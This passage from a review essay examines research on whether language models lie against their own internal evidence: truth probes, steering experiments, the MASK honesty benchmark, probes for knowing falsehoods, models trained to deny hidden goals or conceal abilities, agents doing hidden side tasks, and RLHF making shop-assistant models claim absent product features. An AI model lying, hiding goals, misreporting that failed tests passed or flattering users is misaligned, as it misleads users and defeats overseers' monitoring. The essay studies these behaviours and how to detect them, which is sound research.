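where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves $w$ unchanged. Finding $E$ requires no labels, but the original weights $w$ still come from labelled examples, so only half of the method is label-free. The researchers kept the four conditions in the next table out of the calculation of $E$. The figures are average AUROCs over 14 combinations of model and dataset.

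| Instruction | Ordinary probe | Isolated probe | Probe trained on this instruction | Model's own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question negated ("Is it incorrect?") | 0.650 | 0.802 | 0.805 | 0.665 |
| Answer "No" if correct | 0.640 | 0.781 | 0.805 | 0.617 |
| Answer "False" if correct | 0.665 | 0.787 | 0.803 | 0.593 |
| Answer "0" if correct | 0.787 | 0.809 | 0.810 | 0.769 |

The isolated probe recovered nearly as much performance as a specially trained probe. The gain was even larger in judging whether a response was safe. Negating the question lowered the ordinary probe's score to 0.480, and isolation brought it back up to 0.891.

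The ordinary probe failed mainly where the model followed the reversed instruction, which suggests that it was partly detecting the word the model was about to write. A probe that detects the coming answer will agree with it whether or not it is true, so it can't reveal misreporting. The problem appears late in the model. Halfway through the layers, the ordinary probe scored between 0.781 and 0.786 under the normal, reversed and negated instructions, but nine tenths of the way through, its score had fallen to about 0.64 under the reversed and negated ones.

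Jang and colleagues then trained the probe on the model's ordinary verdicts instead of the answer key, and looked at the items where the model contradicted itself when the question was negated. The isolated probe still matched the original verdict with an AUROC of 0.953. This is good evidence of misreporting in the broad sense, because the activations carried one judgement while the answer expressed the opposite one. The result also resembles the case of the blindsight patient who could report an arrow's direction but not its opposite. The models probably contradicted themselves because they handle reversed instructions poorly, and nothing in the task gave them a reason to mislead.

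### Present or used?

Even a probe that passes every accuracy test doesn't show that the model uses the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that later layers may not use a property that a probe can decode. The direct way to check is to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

Sanyal, Pandey and colleagues (2025) report a negative result in *Confidence is Not Competence*. They trained a probe to predict whether a model would solve a problem, rather than whether a statement was true. The training set had 423 problems that the model had solved and 423 that it hadn't, matched by length and subject, and the probe predicted success with about 74% accuracy at the end of the question. They then pushed the activations along the probe's direction while the model worked on hard mathematics problems. The probe's estimate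 of success rose from 0.04 to 0.97, but the model's accuracy stayed at 8.4%. They found the same result with logic, coding and planning problems, and when they pushed the other way on problems that the model could solve.

The jump to 0.97 is less impressive than it looks. Sanyal and colleagues steered with the probe's own weights, and adding $\alpha w$ to the activations always raises the probe's score, since

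$$w \cdot (h + \alpha w) = w \cdot h + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$$

whatever the direction means to the model. Nor should anyone expect a student to solve a hard problem by becoming convinced that she can. If the model used this signal at all, it would more plausibly affect whether it hedges or declines to answer, which is what changed in Kumaran's steering experiments. The study shows that this signal doesn't control problem-solving ability, but it is weak evidence that models make no use of it.

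Null results can also occur because a model answers falsely so consistently that small changes to its internal states don't alter its answers. In one experiment in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), reward training had led a model to answer one class of questions falsely every time. A classifier still recovered the truth perfectly from the model's internal states, but small pushes along the classifier's direction never produced a truthful answer in 1,000 trials. Because the model gave no truthful answers before the pushes either, it might need a larger push.

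Other interventions did change what models said. Jang and colleagues' direction shifted the verdict toward "correct" in all 14 combinations of model and dataset under the ordinary instruction, while random directions and directions fitted to shuffled labels had essentially no effect. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad pushed the activations just before a model completed a sentence such as "The city of Riga is in" and measured how much the probability of the right word changed, beyond the change for a random word of the same length. Their own direction had the largest effect (0.439 standard deviations). Bürger's direction had nearly as large an effect (0.411), although it sorted statements on new topics poorly. The simple difference between averages had the smallest effect (0.155).

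The best direction for reading the truth may not be the one the model uses. Ying and colleagues found that general truth directions worked as detectors across many domains, but domain-specific ones were better at changing behaviour. One explanation they offer is that a general direction blends several specific ones, and only the specific ones influence the output.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer falsely and broke its activations into thousands of simpler features. They ranked these features by their weight in a single probe and by their influence on the model's answers. The two rankings shared only about 12% of their top features. Removing shared features changed 13% to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers, depending on how many they removed, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only by probe weight and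 1% for random ones. The gap was smaller, 12.2% against 8.5%, when they chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other. Of the 90 answers that changed in one test of 800, 86 went from "true" to "false", and accuracy didn't improve. In signal detection terms, this looks more like a shift in the criterion for answering "true" than a loss of evidence.

### Which controls rule out which explanation

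Testing on held-out topics is the best protection against a probe that learned its facts from the labels, and testing on negated statements can reveal a probe that has learned only which words go together. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) adds a comparison with a floor, the best score a classifier can reach from simple features of the input without seeing the activations. Garg computed such floors from the text for four influential probing studies and found that some of their claims held up, while the text itself largely explained others. Cheang and colleagues' page views serve as the same kind of floor, but few truth probes have been compared with such a simple baseline.

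Training a probe on randomly shuffled labels tests the probing procedure. If the probe still scores above chance on new statements, information has leaked from the training set into the test set. Shuffled labels are also useful in interventions, because almost any large change to the activations will disturb a model's output, and a direction fitted to shuffled labels shows how much disturbance to expect.

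Only an intervention can show that a model uses the information, but not every question requires one. Finding the evidence inside a model is enough to distinguish an indifferent reporter, which has the evidence but doesn't use it, from an ignorant one, which lacks it. An intervention that leaves the model's answers unchanged would support a diagnosis of indifference, provided that the same intervention changes the answers of a model known to use its evidence. To say that a model answered against its own judgement, researchers must also show that the signal guides its answers when it has no reason to misreport.

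A failed probe establishes much less, because the model may represent the truth in a different layer or direction, or in a form that no linear classifier can read, as the counting statements showed on a small scale. Most of these studies also used models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and single-sentence statements, which are very different from the long reasoning of the leading models of late 2026.

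## How do experiments tell lies apart from honest errors?

Researchers can also look for answers that go against a model's own judgement without reading its activations, by comparing its answer in a neutral setting with its answer under pressure. For the capital of Australia, there are four possible results:

| Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | Is the model accurate? | Is it honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
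| Canberra | Canberra | Yes | Yes |
| Canberra | Sydney | Yes | No |
| Sydney | Sydney | No | Yes |
| Sydney | Canberra | No | No |

A model might be asked for the capital of Australia twice, once with nothing at stake and once under pressure. If it says "Sydney" both times, it misinforms the user, but this counts as an honest error. If it says "Sydney" first and "Canberra" under pressure, it counts as dishonest even though its second answer is true, like the prisoner in Sartre's story who means to lie but happens to tell the truth.

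### How MASK scores a lie

The MASK benchmark, by Ren and colleagues, has 1,500 examples of this design. Each concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The prompts that apply the pressure were written by people. Some give the model a role, such as speaking for a company that the truth would embarrass. Others ask it to continue a draft that contains falsehoods, make up a statistic, write disinformation or defend a falsehood it has already told. According to Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *MASK*, 15–25% of the prompts in most categories, and about half of the disinformation prompts, explicitly ask for a claim that contradicts the model's beliefs.

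To find out what a model believes, the researchers ask it a neutral question three times, such as whether living woolly mammoths can be found in the San Diego Zoo. If the answers vary, they record that the model has no belief. If the answers agree and the proposition is yes-or-no, they also ask two related questions, and they record no belief if either answer conflicts with the earlier ones. They skip these steps when the prompt itself tells the model the facts.

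Another language model then reads the response given under pressure and records what it asserts about the proposition. A phrase like "some people say" doesn't count as an assertion. If the response asserts something different from the recorded belief, it counts as a lie. If it asserts nothing definite, it counts as an evasion. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, their final labels matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time.

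The next table gives results for six of their models. We calculated the last column, which leaves out evasions and missing beliefs.

| Model | Honest | Lied | Evaded or had no belief | Accurate belief | Lies as a share of honest answers and lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 82.2% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6% | 28.0% | 50.4% | 72.1% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 78.6% | 67% |
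| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.8% | 53.5% | 25.7% | 71.6% | 72% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 72.5% | 82% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 23.0% | 49% |

Grok 2 and Llama 3.1 405B had almost equally accurate beliefs, but Grok 2 lied more than twice as often.

These rates don't measure how often models lie in ordinary use. Contributors wrote the prompts to work on particular models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the filtering rules required each prompt to produce a deceptive response. Running each prompt once also misses some lies. When Ren and colleagues ran each prompt ten times and counted any contradiction, GPT-4o's rate rose from 44.5% to 63.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 26.6% to 42.1%.

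### Model size and newer models

MASK's honesty score is 100% minus the lie rate, so a model can raise its score by evading questions or having no consistent beliefs. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, scores 87, well above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 73, mostly because it rarely has a consistent belief to contradict. When it had such a belief and gave a clear answer, it lied about half the time.

The negative correlation between training compute and honesty is also affected by examples where a model has no belief. When Ren and colleagues excluded those examples, the correlation weakened but remained negative. When they also ran each prompt ten times, they found no correlation. This further weakens the case that size itself makes models less honest.

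Scores on the leaderboard, which uses 500 private examples, ranged from about 42 to 96 in October 2026. Six of its entries were not on Scale AI's *MASK* leaderboard in September 2025. They scored 96.3, 91.7, 89.7, 85.4, 48.4 and 42.4, and so include both the highest and lowest scores. The highest score had barely changed from 96.1 a year earlier.

Some developers' models did improve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.3, or 82.1 when it reasoned first, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95.3 with reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 scored 57.3 in its January 2025 version and 53.0 in a later one, a difference within the margin of error. A model that scores 96 almost never contradicts its neutral answers, but it may often avoid the question, since Scale Labs reports that evasions and missing beliefs make up roughly 25–35% of responses.

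### Is a neutral answer a belief?

All of this depends on treating a consistent neutral answer as the model's belief, but a model can also answer consistently by chance. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question 80% of the time in any setting. It will give the same answer three times in a row on 52% of attempts. When it does, its next answer will contradict the recorded belief 21% of the time, even without pressure. The two related questions in MASK should remove some of these cases. Researchers could measure how many remain by asking the neutral question a fourth time and counting the contradictions.

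In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples from eight model families in 12 settings, some of them taken from MASK. They first labelled lies by rules such as whether an answer moved toward the user's opinion. That rule counted every change toward the opinion as flattery, but a hint about the opinion sometimes changed answers at random, both toward it and away from it. When GPT-5 reviewed the candidate lies with full information, about 25% of the labels changed. In one setting, where models judged messages presented as their own, 46% changed.

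The pressure may also change what the model believes. In one example, a model speaks for a drug company that has recalled a painkiller over possible contamination. Its manager wants it to talk about packaging instead, and it tells a customer that a packaging defect caused the recall. The prompt states the real reason, so this looks like a lie. But Hopkins and colleagues point out that a model might hold different beliefs while it plays a role, in which case the contradiction wouldn't be a lie. Ren and colleagues tried to limit this problem by leaving out prompts that offer new evidence for the false claim, but they couldn't rule out an effect of the role itself.

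They also checked their labels by asking GPT-4o, outside the role, whether its earlier response had been true. Its replies matched the labels 83.6% of the time. About two thirds of GPT-4o's clear answers were lies, so a model that always said its response was false would match about 67% of the time. The higher match rate gives the labels some support. But the check shows only that GPT-4o rejects the statement after the role ends, which the neutral questions had already shown. It can't show whether the model was tracking the truth while it wrote the statement.

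MASK also can't separate a liar from an indifferent reporter, a model that writes whatever its role requires without using its evidence. MASK's prompts always push toward a falsehood, so both will contradict the answers they give to neutral prompts. Adding matching prompts that push toward the truth wouldn't separate them either, because both would comply. Prompts that let the model choose which falsehood to tell would help more, since an indifferent reporter should sometimes state the truth by accident.

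### Knowing falsehoods

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, avoid the question of intent by looking for knowing falsehoods. A response contains one if it asserts at least one statement that the model believes to be false in that context. Misleading truths don't count, and a knowing falsehood can turn out to be true. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence about what the model believes:

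- The conversation contains clear evidence. For example, an agent sees that a software test has failed and then reports that it passed.
- The model gives the opposite answer when researchers remove the pressure and change as little else as possible.
- The model did well on training data that it could only have learned by taking the statement to be true.

A falsehood is called contextual if the evidence against it is in the conversation, so anyone who reads the transcript can identify it. All other falsehoods are called introspective. For example, a model's denial that it has a hidden goal is introspective because the same words would be true from a model without one.

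Contextual falsehoods are much easier to collect, so they make up nearly all of the FIBS dataset, which has 163,016 labelled transcripts. The researchers used it to train probes on several large models. To test a response, they typically add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compare the probe's readings for the replies "Yes" and "No".

They first tested the probes on agents that did an ordinary computer task and, in some runs, also followed instructions to carry out a hidden one. The best probes detected the hidden work with AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 in two sets of environments, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best language models that read only the agents' actions. The gap was wider when the threshold was set to wrongly flag only 1% of innocent steps. There, the best probe for one large Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the hidden work than a monitor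 based on Kimi K3.

Introspective falsehoods are a better test of whether a probe can detect what a model believes. In one experiment, Hollinsworth and colleagues kept multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten. They added a hint pointing to another answer, then sampled until the same prompt had produced both the original answer and the hinted one. Because both answers come from the same prompt, a probe can't succeed by recognising a prompt that asks for a lie. For Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, the best probes separated the two kinds of answer almost perfectly, as did the probability the models gave to admitting the falsehood when asked. The models' internal states evidently reflect that the hinted answer isn't the one they would normally give, but the same could be true of a model that trusted the hint.

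### Training a model to have something to hide

Researchers can also try to train a model to hold a belief and deny it. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reviewed seven families of such models and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. A model trained to deny having a goal, for example, might only have learned to produce the denial.

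Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning revealed the belief. One had learned that its user was female. When it translated "I went to the bakery" into French, its reasoning mentioned the user's sex and it chose the feminine "allée". When the user asked directly, it reasoned that it should deny knowing, and did. The translation is valuable evidence of the belief because the model used it in a task unrelated to the denial.

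The researchers tested four lie detectors and scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing gives 0.5. On models told to lie, the detectors that used activations or token probabilities had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85. On the trained models, these fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning still scored 0.82, but the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs. They describe the problem as circular because proving that a model holds the belief it denies first requires some way to detect the lie.

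Hollinsworth and colleagues did better on seven models of these types and an eighth of their own. Their probes separated false denials of a hidden goal from true denials of goals the models didn't have, with AUROCs of 0.904 to 0.997 for five of the eight models. The AUROCs were 0.81 and 0.83 for two models with a secret about the user's gender, and 0.63 for one that hid its ability at mathematics. In one comparison, two models denied the same goal, one truthfully and one falsely, and a probe separated their denials with an AUROC of 0.995.

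We should probably expect worse results on harder cases, because the researchers kept only the false denials that the models' reasoning had revealed. The probes also had little advantage over asking the models directly. The median AUROC was 0.908 for the probe and 0.913 for the models' own probability of admitting the falsehood.

Two of the failures show how hard it is to know what a model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the mathematics model didn't believe it had the hidden goal in that context, and the AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. Their own model promoted a fictional cloud company only to business customers. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to those customers but flagged only 2% of its denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the role it plays for free users doesn't "believe" it has the goal.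 Both explanations are plausible, but if researchers explain every missed lie by saying the model lacked the belief, no missed lie could count as evidence against the probe.

### A control for wrong answers

A lie is usually also a wrong answer, so a supposed lie detector may only be detecting errors. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) tried to separate lies from errors by training two models to give the same wrong answers. The first learned to answer factual questions correctly by default and wrongly when the word "TRIGGER" came before the question. The second learned only the wrong answers. On Nyoma's account, only the first model has a true answer that conflicts with the one it gives. Both were versions of GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

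Nyoma compared them with a measure called residual rank. The activations at one layer form a table with a row for each token. A standard calculation finds the main directions in this table and gives each a size, or singular value, $\sigma_i$, from largest to smallest. Residual rank is the share that remains after the first eight:

$$\text{RR} = 1 - \frac{\sigma_1 + \dots + \sigma_8}{\sum_i \sigma_i}$$

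A higher value means a few directions describe the activations less completely. Nyoma interprets this as a sign of conflict inside the model. The table gives the averages for 20 facts.

| Model | Cue-trained, no cue, right answer | Cue-trained, cue present, wrong answer | Trained only on wrong answers | Ratio of the two wrong-answer columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.076 | 0.165 | 0.077 | 2.1 |
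| GPT-2 medium | 0.082 | 0.178 | 0.078 | 2.3 |

So residual rank doesn't rise just because an answer is wrong. But the only condition with a high value is also the only one with the cue. An extra word adds rows to the table, which can matter a lot for a short prompt. If a prompt had ten tokens and all its singular values were equal, residual rank would be 0.20, and two more tokens would raise it to 0.33. Real singular values aren't equal, but the example shows that longer prompts can score higher without any conflict. Nyoma could have tested this explanation by putting the cue before the second model's questions and by teaching the first model a different cue that didn't change its answers.

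The second model may also still have the right answers stored. GPT-2 had learned from a great deal of text before this training, and teaching it to write wrong answers needn't erase that knowledge. If the knowledge survived, the second model was also contradicting it, yet its residual rank was no higher than that of a model answering correctly, which would count against Nyoma's interpretation.

Nyoma then tested three newer models without any special training. Each model answered a question plainly, then answered it again in a story that treated a falsehood as true. He kept only the facts that the model knew and lied about. The false answer had the higher residual rank for all 18 facts with Qwen2.5-1.5B, all 40 with Qwen2.5-7B and all 34 with Phi-3-mini, with average ratios of 1.4 to 2.6. On Phi-3-mini, residual rank averaged 0.117 for honest answers, 0.198 for unintended errors and 0.300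 for lies.

This result is very consistent, but only the lies came with story instructions. In a separate test with 20 facts, Nyoma lengthened the honest prompts by repeating the word "Note:" until they were as long as the lie prompts. The ratio fell from 1.49 to 1.33, and all 20 lies still scored higher. But repeated words are a weak control because their activations are probably similar and add few new directions. A better comparison would use the same story instructions with a true answer.

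A bluffing game comes closer to that. The model had to either help a teammate or make an opponent believe something false, using a lie of its own choosing. The lie again scored higher for all 24 facts with Qwen2.5-7B and all 11 with Phi-3-mini. Both versions were games with prompts of similar length, so this is better evidence that the measure detects something about deceiving than the 2.1 to 2.3 ratio is. The measure could still be detecting the instruction to deceive rather than a conflict with known facts.

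### The same words from a model that knows and one that doesn't

Researchers can control for wording more strictly by comparing lies and honest answers with exactly the same wording. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026) does this with an existing set of questions about hazardous subjects. Models sometimes say "I do not know the answer" truthfully, and sometimes say it when another test has shown that they do know.

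The researchers compared two kinds of direction in the model's activations, neither of which requires examples labelled as lies. To get a persona direction, they had a model play deceptive and honest characters, then subtracted its average activations in the honest roles from those in the deceptive ones. To get a knowledge direction, they used 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They wrote the same denial of knowledge after every question, then subtracted the average activations for the unanswerable questions from those for the answerable ones.

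On the full set of replies from Llama-3.3-70B, the best persona direction reached an AUROC of 0.919, barely above the 0.916 of a rule that checks only whether the reply denies knowledge, without reading any activations. The rule scored this well because 125 of the 139 lies were denials. A persona direction built from characters who hide what they know flagged 88% of the lies but also 95% of the honest denials.

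The next table covers only replies with the same wording. Al Zami and colleagues also scored 1,000 random directions, and the table gives the value that only 2.5% of them exceeded. That value is a much better baseline than 0.5, because random directions can separate two small groups well by chance.

| Model | Knowledge direction | Highest value expected from random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.793 | 0.733 |
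| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The knowledge direction worked on Llama and Mistral, barely worked on Qwen and failed on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies. The three main persona directions scored 0.712 to 0.721 on Llama, which random directions could match. One of them passed on Mistral, scoring 0.784. Most of what the persona directions detected on Llama was therefore the wording of a denial, which a user could see without access to the activations.

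This is some of the best evidence that knowledge can distinguish a lie from an identical honest statement, but it isn't decisive, because the lies and the honest denials answered different questions. If the questions the models knew the answers to were easier or more familiar, the direction might be tracking familiarity, as some of the probes in the previous section did. The direction would also be a poor lie detector. Across five sets of lies told by Llama, it caught only 21% at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of honest answers.

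### Lies on request

Experimenters often just tell the model to lie, since this produces many falsehoods on facts it knows. Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, define hallucination as the chance of a wrong answer when the model answers normally, and lying as that chance when it has an instruction or incentive to answer falsely:

$$P(\text{hallucination}) = 1 - P(\text{truth}), \qquad P(\text{lying}) = 1 - P(\text{truth} \mid \text{intent to lie})$$

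The second quantity includes errors from ignorance. One experiment therefore used questions that Llama-3.1-8B got wrong less than 10% of the time when asked normally and more than 90% of the time when told to lie.

The model has 1,024 attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. Huan and colleagues switched off the 12 whose removal most reduced lying, and the model then made no more errors when told to lie than when answering normally. In another experiment, they pushed the activations along a direction that separates honest from dishonest prompts. This raised the share of honest answers from 20% to 60%, even though the model was still told to lie. Pushing the other way lowered it to zero.

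Removing components can't teach a model a new fact, so the right answer must have been available all along. Instructed lying is therefore a clear case of a false report despite good internal evidence. However, the 12 heads may not be specific to lying. They might carry any instruction to answer in an unusual way, so that without them the model ignores the request and answers normally. Huan and colleagues found that pushing toward honesty lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test only slightly, from 61.3% to 59.4%, but this test doesn't require unusual answers. A more informative test would be to tell the model to reply with a rhyme or a made-up name, then switch off the same heads.

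Huan and colleagues also plotted activations for truths, hallucinations and lies. The three groups separated, with hallucinations closer to truths than lies were. The truths and hallucinations came from prompts that asked for honest answers, while the lies came from prompts that asked for dishonest ones, so the plot may partly reflect which instruction the model received.

### Lies nobody asked for

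A detector tested on instructed lies may be recognising the instruction, which is absent when a model lies unprompted. The person who requests a lie also expects it, so the model may not be trying to deceive anyone. Experiments with instructed lies can still show that a model is able to report against its evidence, and they give researchers reliable labels for ruling out bad detectors. They don't establish how often models lie unprompted, or that those lies look the same inside the model as instructed ones.

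The evidence so far suggests that detectors often don't carry over from one kind of lie to another. Cooney and colleagues' detectors did much worse on lies that models were trained to tell than on lies they were instructed to tell. Hopkins and colleagues trained Gemma 3 models to recognise their own lies, which raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training. On other kinds it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking a model without this training. Unprompted lies are also hard to collect. When Nyoma put social pressure on Qwen2.5-1.5B without telling it to lie, the model gave in on only 1 of 27 facts.

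Huan and colleagues came somewhat closer by having a model sell a product with known faults. This setting didn't require any mention of lying, but a seller could gain by it. Pushing the model's activations toward honesty gave better combinations of honesty and sales than changing its personality through the prompt. So the direction they had found with explicit instructions also affected falsehoods that served a goal.

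Hollinsworth and colleagues studied falsehoods that models tell without the user asking for them. They used 90 politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China often repeat the government's position. The same model sometimes answered truthfully and sometimes did not. On every model except the smallest, all four kinds of probe separated the truthful answers from the untruthful ones with AUROCs of at least 0.98.

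This gives some support to the idea that a detector trained mostly on other falsehoods can catch unprompted ones. But Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled the answers, and the researchers used only those it rated almost certainly deceptive or almost certainly truthful. The truthful and deceptive answers also use different language, so a probe could succeed by recognising official phrases. Researchers could test this with statements that use the same official language but that the model has good reason to consider true, much as Al Zami and colleagues compared false denials with honest ones.

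## Does training for approval make models indifferent to the truth?

In most of those experiments, the prompt gave the model its reason to answer falsely. Training can create similar pressure on every prompt. RLHF adjusts a model toward answers that people rate highly, and people don't rate answers only for truth. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues found that raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. Training toward such preferences sometimes made models less truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable.

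A model that flatters its users could still track the truth and depart from it only to flatter them. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang and colleagues argue that RLHF more broadly reduces how much a model's claims depend on its beliefs, which brings the model closer to Frankfurt's bullshitter than to his liar.

### A shop assistant trained to please

In their main experiment, two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, acted as shop assistants. A customer needs a product with a particular feature, such as an OLED screen, but can see only the prices of three options. The assistant also has a list of each option's features. The researchers made three versions of each of 1,200 scenarios. In one the cheapest option had the feature, in another it lacked the feature, and in the third the list left this unclear. Another language model then recorded whether the assistant's reply claimed that the cheapest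 option had the feature, denied it or expressed uncertainty.

The researchers compared each original model with a version that RLHF had trained to satisfy customers. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8b.

| Feature in the list | Claims it is present, before RLHF | Claims it is present, after RLHF | Expresses uncertainty, before RLHF | Expresses uncertainty, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
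| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 8.8% | 1.0% |
| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% | 62.3% | 9.7% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 26.3% | 6.3% |

In one example with Llama-2-7b, the customer needed an OLED television, and the list didn't give the screen type of two of the options. The original model told the customer so. The trained model replied that these two could offer deeper blacks and more vibrant colours, the usual selling points of an OLED screen.

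The last two rows of the table involve different faults. When the list leaves the matter open, the assistant has no evidence to contradict, and the honest answer is that it doesn't know. DeVilling gives a similar example, in which a model without access to a clock told a user that it was 3:47 PM in Tokyo and admitted only when challenged that it couldn't know. When the feature is absent, the prompt contains the evidence against the assistant's claim.

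Liang and colleagues measured the association between the list and the claims with Cramér's V, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly. It fell from 0.575 before RLHF to 0.269 after. They also asked the models directly whether they believed the product had the feature. After RLHF, the models made more positive claims, especially where their stated belief was low. Liang and colleagues conclude that the trained model is more "uncommitted to reporting" the truth than confused about it.

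### The Bullshit Index

To measure indifference, they compare two numbers for each statement. The first is the model's belief $p$, which is the probability it gives to "yes" when asked whether the statement is true. The second is its claim $y$, which is 1 if it tells the user that the statement is true and 0 if it doesn't. The Bullshit Index is

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r|, \qquad r = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma_p}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

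where $\mu_1$ is the model's average belief in the statements it claims are true, $\mu_0$ is its average belief in the others, $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of its beliefs, and $q$ is the share of statements it claims are true. The correlation $r$ is near zero if the model makes the same claims whatever it believes, and the index is then near 1.

The index ignores the sign of $r$, so a sincere reporter and a consistent liar can both score near 0, because the claims of both depend closely on their beliefs. Liang and colleagues tell them apart by the sign, which is positive for the sincere reporter and negative for the liar. Honest mistakes also give a low index, because the claims still follow the model's beliefs.

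On the unedited shopping scenarios, RLHF raised the index by 0.285, with a 95% interval from 0.216 to 0.355. The relation between belief and claim clearly changed, but the correlation between them can fall for reasons other than indifference to the truth.

### A lean toward yes

Signal detection theory can separate two of those reasons. We count cases where the feature is present as true statements, cases where it is absent as false ones, and a positive claim as a "yes". For Llama-3-8b, the hit rate rises from 0.875 to 0.978 and the false-alarm rate from 0.118 to 0.679. We calculated the following values from the published rates.

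| Model | d′ before RLHF | d′ after RLHF | c before RLHF | c after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8b | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.0 | −1.2 |
| Llama-2-7b | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.1 | −1.1 |

Before training, neither model had much bias toward either response. Afterwards, both were heavily biased toward "yes", and their claims also distinguished present features from absent ones less well.

Llama-3-8b's false claims about absent features rose from 12% to 68%, more because its criterion shifted toward claiming features than because its sensitivity fell. The shift alone would have raised them to 53%, and the loss of sensitivity alone to 21%.

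The trained model's replies also remained informative about the truth, which an indifferent model's would not be. Suppose that half of the products have the feature. The trained model claims that most products have it, and these claims are right only 59% of the time, down from 88% before training. But when it gives any other reply, the feature is absent 94% of the time, up from 88%. For an indifferent model, both figures would be 50%.

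This calculation assumes that the evidence for present and absent features has equal spread. It also pools scenarios that may differ in difficulty, and it counts expressions of uncertainty as denials. If we count them as positive claims instead, Llama-3-8b's d′ falls from 2.1 to 1.6 and its criterion moves from −0.7 to −1.5. The loss of sensitivity is smaller under this count, but the lean toward positive claims remains.

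That loss of sensitivity also depends on a small number of replies. At a false-alarm rate of 67.9%, Llama-3-8b would have needed a hit rate of 99.7% to keep its original sensitivity, and its actual rate was 97.8%. If the language model that judged the replies had misread one positive claim in 50, correcting this error would return d′ to about 2.4, its value before training. For Llama-2-7b, the judge would have to have misread nearly one in 20. Liang and colleagues checked their automatic judge against people on labelling types of misleading language, but not on this simpler task. RLHF may therefore have reduced the sensitivity of the models' claims, but the evidence for the lean is much stronger.

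### What the index counts as indifference

The index can't separate a lean from indifference. Imagine a reporter whose beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and who claims that a statement is true whenever its belief exceeds a threshold $t$. Its claims depend completely on its beliefs, whatever the threshold. But the correlation works out as

$$r = \sqrt{3t(1-t)}$$

so the index is 0.13 with a threshold of 50%, 0.48 with a threshold of 10% and 0.76 with a threshold of 2%. The factor $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$ causes most of this, because it shrinks as one claim becomes more common. If the reporter claims that everything is true, the correlation is undefined, although such a reporter is about as indifferent as one can be.

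We can estimate how much this matters in the shop by assuming that the assistant's beliefs always match the list. Llama-3-8b's index for present and absent features would then have risen from 0.24 to 0.60. The change in its criterion alone would have raised the index to 0.46, and the loss of sensitivity alone to 0.44, so each accounts for roughly half of the rise.

Liang and colleagues could reply that a very low criterion is itself a kind of disregard for truth. A shop assistant who claims that a product has a feature when they think there is only a 2% chance that it does is being careless. That seems right, but it is a different fault from ignoring the evidence, and the index doesn't distinguish the two. An AUROC for how well a model's beliefs separate the statements it claims are true from the rest would help. The threshold reporter would score 1 at every threshold, while a reporter that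 ignored its beliefs would score 0.5.

The opposite problem arises when beliefs barely vary. In a further test, Liang and colleagues calculated the index for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on scenarios where the assistant was selling something with a known fault, such as a high-risk investment fund. They asked each model whether it believed the fault was real, then checked whether its reply to the customer explicitly disclosed it. The index was 0.987 for GPT-4o and 0.952 for GPT-4o mini, which they interpret as substantial indifference to truth. But the prompt described every fault, so the models should have believed nearly all of them were real. If belief is almost always close to 1, it can't explain why a model discloses some faults and not others, and the index will be close to 1 however the model decides. (The correlations printed beside these scores, such as −0.48 for GPT-4o mini, fit the formula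 only if the decimal point is one place out.) This version of the test also treats omitting a fault the same as denying it.

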